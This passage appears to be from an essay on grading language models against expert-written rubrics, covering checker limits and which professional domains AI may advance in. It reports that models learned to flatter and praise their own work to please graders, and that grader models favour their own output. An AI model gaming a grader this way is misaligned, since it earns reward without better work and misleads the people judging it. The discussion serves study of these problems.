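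*LLM's Verification Problem* raises a difficulty with using one model to check another. If checking is almost as hard as solving, the checker is likely to make the same mistakes. Criteria written by an expert partly avoid this, because they supply knowledge the grader might lack. A grader given the correct deadline only has to find it in the answer. But the criteria can't cover a mistake the expert didn't foresee, such as a correct deadline followed by advice to ignore it.

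Models also learn to please the grader. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) found that a model began opening its answers with flattery and praising its own work, and they had to add criteria against both. Epoch's November test found that models preferred their own output to better work by humans. A grader with this bias would reward a model for not changing.

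If these problems prove manageable, AI's success in a domain should depend less on whether the work is naturally easy to check. AI would then improve fastest wherever experts can easily write good criteria, which could include much of law, medicine and consulting. Work whose results take months to judge would probably still lag, because an expert can list what a good legal letter contains much more easily than what will keep a business healthy for five years.
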